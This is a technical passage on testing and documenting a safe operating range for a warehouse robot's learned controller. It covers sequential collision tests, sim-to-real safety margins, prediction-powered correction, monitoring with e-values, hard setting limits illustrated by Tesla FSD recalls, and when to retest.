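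Before each step, the engineer can also look for signs that it would change the controller's behavior more than its size suggests. If moving from 0.7 to 0.8 makes some action 50 times as likely in recorded situations, an intermediate value is a better choice. For a target return or cost, the engineer can instead count the training episodes with similar values. A step should also stay inside the training range, preferably some distance from its end.

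Each trial can use the full 5% error allowance, as in fixed-sequence testing, if the engineer stops for good at the first failure. This holds even if earlier results determine the size of the next step, as long as every trial uses fresh, independent episodes.

The trial needs a stopping rule too. A test of 2,000 episodes allows 12 collisions, so the engineer can end it at the thirteenth without increasing the risk of a wrong acceptance. At boldness 0.9, where the measured rate was 1.55%, the test would end after about 840 episodes on average, with 13 collisions instead of 31. Thirteen may still be far too many on a floor with people, so steps beyond the tested range should be tried in simulation first. In a later trial on the floor, the operator needs to be able to return the robot to the last setting that passed as soon as something goes wrong.

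## Setting margins and keeping the envelope valid in use

The warehouse robot passed its tests at boldness 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, though at 0.7 it passed by one collision. The 5% error limit on those tests covers only random variation in the simulated episodes. Safety margins have to cover the possibility that the real robot collides more often than the simulated one, that traffic changes or brakes wear, or that the robot doesn't run at exactly the boldness it is set to.

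An engineer can put a margin on the limit, by testing against a stricter collision ceiling, or on the setting, by keeping operators some distance inside the last value that passed. A margin on the limit is better for anything that changes the collision rate at a given setting. Converting such a change into a margin on the setting would require the slope of the curve relating collision rate to setting, which varies. Raising boldness by 0.1 adds 0.075 percentage points to the measured collision rate between 0.5 and 0.7, but 0.475 points between 0.7 and 0.9. A margin on the setting is better when it is unclear which setting the robot is actually using.

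### What the confidence bound leaves out

Simulated collision rates may be wrong if the simulated floor has the wrong friction or the simulated forklift drivers give way too often. To estimate this error, the engineer runs the same scenarios in simulation and on the real floor, then divides the real collision rate by the simulated one. To set the margin, the engineer divides the maximum allowed real collision rate by the largest plausible value of this ratio. The collision rate in simulated tests must not exceed the result.

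Collisions are too rare to give that ratio directly. If the true collision rate is 0.45% both in simulation and on the floor, it would take about 56 collisions in some 12,000 floor episodes to show with 95% confidence that the floor rate is at most 1.25 times the simulated one. An engineer with that many floor episodes wouldn't need the simulator. In practice, an engineer can instead compare something more common, such as near misses or stopping distances, and assume that collisions follow the same ratio.

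Operating conditions can also change after the tests. Suppose that at boldness 0.5 the robot collides in 0.3% of episodes on quiet shifts and 1.05% on busy ones. With 20% busy shifts the average is 0.45%, as measured, but with 40% it is 0.6%, a third higher. If the engineer has a rate for each condition, the same weighted average gives the margin for any expected mix, and this margin should also be applied to the limit. Measuring those rates in real trials takes planning. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares six ways of choosing which camera viewpoints, table heights and object positions to test with a budget of 100 real trials.

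It is often simpler to exclude much worse conditions, such as a wet floor, from the envelope, but then a person or a system has to recognise them. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sees evidence that Tesla's system for detecting poor visibility can fail to detect it and warn the driver. Its investigation covers more than 3.2 million cars with Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system.

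A setting needs a margin if the robot may not follow it exactly. For example, a speed cap that works by counting wheel turns is wrong by 2% if the wheels are 2% larger than the software assumes. The engineer can log the value the robot follows and compare it with the value the operator chose. If they differ by up to 0.02, an envelope of 0.3–0.5 shrinks to 0.32–0.48. The lower limit moves too, because a robot running below 0.3 might fall short of the minimum return. Boldness needs no such margin because the software passes its value straight to the network.

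Wear raises the collision rate at every setting, so the margin for wear applies to the limit. The engineer can set this margin by comparing collision rates with new parts and with parts at the end of their service life. If all the tests use the worn parts instead, no extra margin for wear is needed.

No margin of either kind covers changes of setting during a run, which need tests of their own.

### The margin in the worked example

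Suppose comparisons of near misses suggest that the field collision rate may be 1.25 times the simulated rate. To keep the collision rate within 1% on the floor, the robot must keep it within 1%/1.25 = 0.8% in simulation. The engineer repeats the binomial tests in the same fixed order with a limit of 0.8%.

| Boldness, in test order | p-value, 1% ceiling | p-value, 0.8% ceiling | Largest factor at which it passes | Mean return |
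|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 1.27 | 68 |
| 0.3 | below 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 2.18 | 61 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 1.03 | 73 |

The 0.7 setting now fails, so the envelope shrinks from 0.3–0.7 to 0.3–0.5. Both ranges include the untested values in between, which assumes that collisions and return only rise with boldness. The best available return falls by about 7%, from 73 to 68.

The operator loses that return mainly for lack of evidence. The measured rate at 0.7 was 0.6%, and 1.25 times that is only 0.75%. If a fresh test of 6,000 simulated episodes gave the same rate (36 collisions), the p-value would be about 0.04 and 0.7 would pass. A setting with a true rate of exactly 0.6% would pass that test only about half the time, but simulated episodes may take little enough compute that the test is worth running.

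The engineer has to choose the factor before the tests, like any other criterion. With a factor of 1.3, setting 0.5 would have failed, and because the test order starts there, no setting would have passed. The example also treats the factor of 1.25 as certain. If it were an upper confidence bound with a 2.5% chance of being too low, the tests would be left with a permitted error of only 2.5%, and setting 0.5 would fail with its p-value of 0.04.

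### Counting the same uncertainty twice

Suppose the engineer multiplies the factor of 1.25 for simulator error by 1.33 for busier shifts and 1.1 for wear. The product is 1.83, which lowers the ceiling to 0.55% and raises the p-value at boldness 0.5 to about 0.35, so again no setting passes. Using all three factors may be right if the floor runs that produced the 1.25 used new robots on a typical mix of shifts. If those runs used robots from daily service during the busiest weeks, the 1.25 already includes wear and traffic, and the other two factors count them again.

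The same thing happens when an engineer lowers the ceiling for simulator error and then also takes 0.1 off the top of the range "to allow for the simulator", or adds a factor for the mix when every test already took place on busy shifts. The engineer can guard against this by recording, beside each factor, which data it came from and how those data differ from the tests.

### Correcting many simulated results with a few real ones

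Prediction-powered inference replaces the guessed factor with a measured correction. It combines a large number of cheap predictions, here simulated episodes, with a small number of real results:

1. Draw scenarios at random from those the robot will meet in use.
2. Run a small random share of them, $n$, both on the floor and in simulation.
3. Run the other $N$ only in simulation.
4. Take the average of the $N$ simulated results and add the average difference between floor and simulation in the $n$ pairs.

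If $s$ is a simulated result and $y$ a real one, the estimate is

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - s_i).$$

The second term removes the simulator's average error, whatever its size, so the estimate is right on average even with a poor simulator.

Suppose the warehouse robot has near misses in 8% of 10,000 simulated episodes. Another 400 scenarios are run both on the floor and in simulation, with 44 near misses on the floor (11%) and 36 in simulation (9%). Adding that gap of 2 percentage points to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 10%. This is lower than the 11% seen on the floor because those 400 scenarios were harder than average, with a simulated near-miss rate of 9% rather than 8%. If the floor and simulation results differed in only 20 of the 400 scenarios, the standard error is 1.15 percentage points, against 1.56 for the floor runs alone.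 Without the simulator, that precision would take about 745 floor runs.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a real robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They used 60 paired trials at a time and between 700 and about 2,100 extra simulations. For one policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. The 90% confidence interval for its average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved more than 25% of the real trials. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, they saved just over 20%. When they restricted the second policy to three easier starting positions, the correlation dropped to −0.05 and the simulations saved no real trials.

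The guarantee also requires the extra simulations to come from the same distribution as the real scenarios. Badithela and colleagues took their extra objects from a separate library of 3D models, because no large collection of real objects with matching models exists. They filtered out objects unlike the real ones, but the two distributions still match only approximately.

If the robot collides equally often on the floor and in simulation, the correction reduces the error only when more than half of the floor collisions also occur in the simulated copy of the same episode. Otherwise the differences between floor and simulated results vary more than the floor results do. Few simulators are likely to predict individual collisions that well, so the method suits return and near misses better than collisions.

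A partial remedy is to give the simulator less weight. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by a coefficient chosen from the data. With that coefficient at its best value, the variance of the estimate is

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

times the variance from the real tests alone, where $k$ is the number of extra simulations and $\rho$ the correlation. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the necessary real tests to 19%, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces them only to 75%. However, the confidence intervals rely on a variance estimated from few pairs. In a check by Badithela and colleagues, such intervals contained the true value less often as the number of simulations grew, which is a serious fault in an acceptance test.

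Farzaneh and Simeone describe a version with e-values, which are betting scores that allow a test to stop early. It tries several simulator weights in parallel and shifts towards those that gather evidence fastest. At full weight, the corrected loss can reach 2 instead of 1, so the largest safe bet under a 1% ceiling is half as large. An episode with no collision in either simulation or reality then adds at most half as much evidence as before.

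Once the engineer has a valid upper bound on the field rate from these methods, they compare it directly with the 1% ceiling. Applying the factor of 1.25 as well would count the simulator's error twice.

### A margin calibrated on damaged robots

A margin can also come from measurements on many robots. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) simulated the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid H1 with weakened joints, extra loads and reduced grip. Each mission offers a direct route over hazards, a mixed route, a long easy detour, and the option of declining. After the damage, the robot makes two trial runs on easier ground, and a model uses them to predict its chance of success on each terrain. The planner multiplies these chances along each route to get the route's predicted chance of success. It takes the fastest route whose predicted chance is at least 0.7 plus a margin,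 and declines if there is none. The loss is the share of all missions in which it picks a route whose measured chance of success is below 0.7.

Iqbal and Kumar set the margin by conformal risk control on 100 damaged robots held out from the model's training. A larger margin can increase the loss here, because it may rule out a fast route that the robot could have managed and send it down one whose difficulty the model underestimates. To keep the guarantee, they replaced each robot's loss at a given margin with its "upper envelope", the largest loss at that margin or any larger one.

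With 100 robots and a 5% target, the average of these adjusted losses can be at most 4.05%. With the same 100 robots and a target below about 1%, no margin would qualify and the planner would decline everything. A 0.1% limit, like the delivery robot's ceiling on serious collisions, would need at least 999 calibration robots.

| Target | Go2, bad routes chosen | Go2, missions declined | H1, bad routes chosen | H1, missions declined |
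|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 5.3% | 13.5% | 16.0% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 6.9% | 9.4% | 22.3% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 7.7% | 4.1% | 36.4% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 11.7% | 1.0% | 59.9% |

These are averages over 20 random divisions of the robots. In one division, the H1 planner chose bad routes in 5.7% of missions despite the 5% target, which is consistent with the guarantee because it holds only on average. The total also includes declined missions, so at the 5% target, bad routes were 4.1% of all H1 missions but 6.4% of those it accepted. The limit applies to route choices and does not limit falls.

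The guarantee covers a new robot only if its damage comes from the same population as the calibration robots' damage, which had at most three weakened joints and set ranges of load and grip. Iqbal and Kumar also tested 80 Go2 robots with damage beyond those ranges. The planner chose bad routes in 3.5% of missions, still under 5%, but it declined 46.6% of missions. A separate check makes it decline when a robot's trial runs look unfamiliar, which probably explains part of the high rate of declined missions. The calibration does not ensure the same result for other kinds of damage.

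The experiment is also relevant to wear because it shows that old tests can be a poor guide. On the Go2, a model based on nearly undamaged robots scored 0.60 at ranking the hazardous terrains, while an average over other damaged robots scored 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two trial runs raised the score to 0.87 and caused 0.05 falls per robot. Trying every hazard four times gave the same score but caused 17.5 falls per robot. A few easy check runs after a repair or a hard knock may be more useful than many results from when the robot was new, though so far the evidence comes only from simulation.

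### Writing the envelope down

An envelope is valid only for the controller and conditions behind it, so the operator needs these in writing along with the range. For the warehouse robot, the statement could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controller | Network version 4.2, identified by a checksum of its weights; braking software 1.9 |
| Permitted settings | Boldness 0.3 to 0.5; 0.3 after every restart |
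| Changes of setting | Only while the robot is standing still between episodes |
| Operating conditions | Dry floor, normal lighting, at most six forklifts, at most 20% busy shifts |
| Acceptance criteria | Collisions in at most 1% of episodes on the floor; mean return of at least 60; 5% chance of a wrong acceptance |
| Evidence | 2,000 simulated episodes at each tested setting, with the test order fixed in advance |
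| Margin | Factor of 1.25 for simulator error, from near misses of robots in daily service |
| Assumption | Collisions and return only rise between 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or earlier if a listed event requires a retest |

Stating the assumption lets someone check it. If service records show more collisions at 0.4 than at 0.5, the case for the untested settings is in doubt, even if the average rate is acceptable. The checksum matters because two networks with the same version label may have different weights.

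### Hard limits and selectable driving styles

The software that passes the setting to the network should reject values outside the envelope, such as 0.9, and keep the last valid one. Stating the range in a manual does not prevent anyone from entering such a value. A check only in the operator's app is weaker, since a script or another program may bypass the app.

Cars with selectable driving styles show what happens without such limits. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a function that let Teslas roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Drivers enabled it through a profile setting in the test version of FSD, and it worked only if the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and all roads at the junction had speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla introduced the function in October 2020. After two meetings with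 NHTSA in January 2022, the company recalled 53,822 cars to remove the function with a software update, although it knew of no collisions the function had caused.

Insurance Journal (2022) describes a rolling-stop function that appeared to break state laws requiring a complete stop. A setting can therefore be unacceptable whatever its collision rate, so acceptance criteria should include legal rules. The profile names were a poor guide to behaviour. Insurance Journal links rolling stops to the "Assertive" profile, while The Drive's *Tesla recalls 54000 cars with FSD Beta for rolling through stop signs* reports that "Average" allowed them too.

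In October 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla about a faster mode called "Mad Max", after drivers reported that it exceeded speed limits. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the human driver is fully responsible. That may settle who is liable, but it doesn't stop drivers from selecting the mode.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has since approved a hard limit on the speed margin in Tesla's European system, which is the percentage by which the car may exceed the posted limit. According to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), RDW announced on 3 November 2026 that the maximum would fall from 50% to 10% and that the margin would return to zero at every start. On a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, the top speed allowed falls from 195 to 143 km/h. The reset also prevents one driver's choice from carrying over unnoticed to the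 next trip. Tesla had agreed the 10% figure with the German government, so it looks more like a negotiated limit than one derived from collision rates. Sweden had asked for no margin at all, according to Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită* (2026).

### How fast the setting and the surroundings may change

Even a change towards caution can be dangerous if it is sudden. The Teslarati column *Tesla tinkering with Speed Profiles on FSD v14.2.1 has gone too far* complains that switching from "Mad Max" to the next slower profile makes the car slow so abruptly that the occupants tip forward. This is only an anecdote, but a warehouse robot would have the same problem if someone turned down its boldness and it braked hard in front of a forklift.

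The simplest rule is to allow changes only between episodes, as in training. If operators need to change boldness during an episode, the engineer can set a maximum rate of change, such as 0.05 per second, and test it. In each test episode, the setting changes at that rate, in either direction, starting at a random moment. In extra episodes, it changes just before a crossing. With 2,000 randomly timed episodes and the 0.8% ceiling, up to nine collisions are acceptable. The engineer should count collisions in the extra episodes separately because those episodes are harder than normal use.

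The surroundings can also change too fast for the controller. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) studies a driving program that keeps learning while traffic changes between calm and aggressive. A second network summarises recent traffic as a list of numbers and forecasts how much these numbers will change over the next ten updates. If the forecast change is larger than those from which the program has safely recovered before, the program lowers the risk it accepts for any single action and replaces riskier actions with safer ones.

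In simulated motorway merging, this reduced the share of unsafe steps in the 1,000 steps after a traffic change from 6.9% to 4.4%. That share is a poor measure of recovery from any one change, because traffic switched on about half of all steps and each window contained hundreds of changes. The paper also doesn't fully report how well the program still did its task, and extreme caution could produce the same figures. The warehouse robot's network doesn't learn in service, so it has no recovery to measure, but its operator could use the same basic idea and lower boldness to 0.3 whenever traffic changes faster than it did in the tests.

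### Monitoring

An operator needs to know both whether the current run is about to go wrong and whether the collision rate is still within the limit. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first question with a warning system for pilots who test aircraft with uncertain handling. The researchers simulated flights with randomly varied aircraft until 50 had become unsafe, defined as a sideways acceleration of 0.5 g or more. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from its last three states, then compares the prediction's distance to the nearest unsafe example with its distance to the nearest safe one. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that at most a chosen share of unsafe flights goes without a timely warning.

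In 500 test flights for each of ten versions, the share of missed warnings stayed below the chosen limit. With 50 unsafe examples, the lowest limit the method can guarantee is about 2%. The method doesn't limit false alarms, and a simpler rule based on predicted sideways acceleration avoided them at least as well. A quarter of a second is about as long as a simple human reaction takes, so such a warning would suit an automatic stop better than a person. For the warehouse robot, an engineer could collect 50 simulated collisions at permitted settings and have the alarm stop the robot. This guarantee would hold only if real collisions develop like the simulated ones.

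Checking the collision rate over months raises the problem of repeated looks. If the operator tests each week's results separately at the 5% level, a robot exactly at the limit has up to a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. E-values avoid this, because they remain valid however often somebody looks. The imaginary gambler now bets that the rate is above the 1% ceiling and multiplies the wealth after each episode by

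$$1+\mu(L-0.01),$$

where $L$ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With μ = 1, a collision nearly doubles the wealth and a clean episode reduces it by 1%. If the true rate is 1% or less, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the rate has been 2% from the start, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 800 episodes.

This works badly if the robot gets worse later, because after thousands of good episodes the wealth is almost zero and would take a long time to recover. The operator can instead reset it to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Resetting removes the lifetime limit on false alarms, but with an alarm level of 10,000 they are on average at least 10,000 episodes apart. A rise in the collision rate to 2% takes about 2,400 episodes to detect, or nearly 50 collisions. That is under three days for a fleet that runs 1,000 episodes a day, but about seven weeks for one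 robot that runs 50.

Near misses give an earlier warning. With the same alarm level and a well-chosen bet, an increase in near misses from 10% to 20% of episodes triggers the alarm after about 200 episodes. Near misses may increase without more collisions, so a near-miss alarm is a reason to lower boldness and investigate, while a collision alarm is a reason to suspend the envelope. The operator should also keep separate counts for each setting and condition, because a year of good results with every robot at 0.5 on quiet shifts is no evidence about busy shifts.

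### When to test again

The envelope is no longer valid after any retraining, even a short run on new data with the same program, because the new network may behave quite differently, as Cone and colleagues' networks did. The engineer has to start again with the pilot sweep. The old results can still save some work. Luo and colleagues show that logs from an earlier policy can replace the simulator in their correction if the new policy runs on some of the same scenarios and the two sets of results correlate.

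Changes around the network also call for tests. A new camera, different tyres, an update to the braking software, a new warehouse layout or more forklifts than the statement allows can alter the collision rate at every setting. If the network is the same and the change is small, retesting the two ends, 0.3 and 0.5, may be enough, as long as there is still good reason to believe that collisions and return only rise between them. RDW called Tesla's reduced speed margin a minor change but still checked how the car behaved with it. A later update made drivers separately confirm any maximum speed above the displayed value, and RDW tested it on its own track and on public roads, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*.

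A collision alarm also requires a retest, but the engineer should find the cause first. If the simulator was too optimistic, running more simulated episodes will repeat the mistake, and the engineer needs to revise the factor of 1.25. If the brakes have worn beyond what the tests covered, new brakes may restore the old envelope after a short check. Meanwhile, the operator can lower boldness to 0.3 only if the cause is unlikely to affect that setting too. Otherwise, the operator has to stop the robot.
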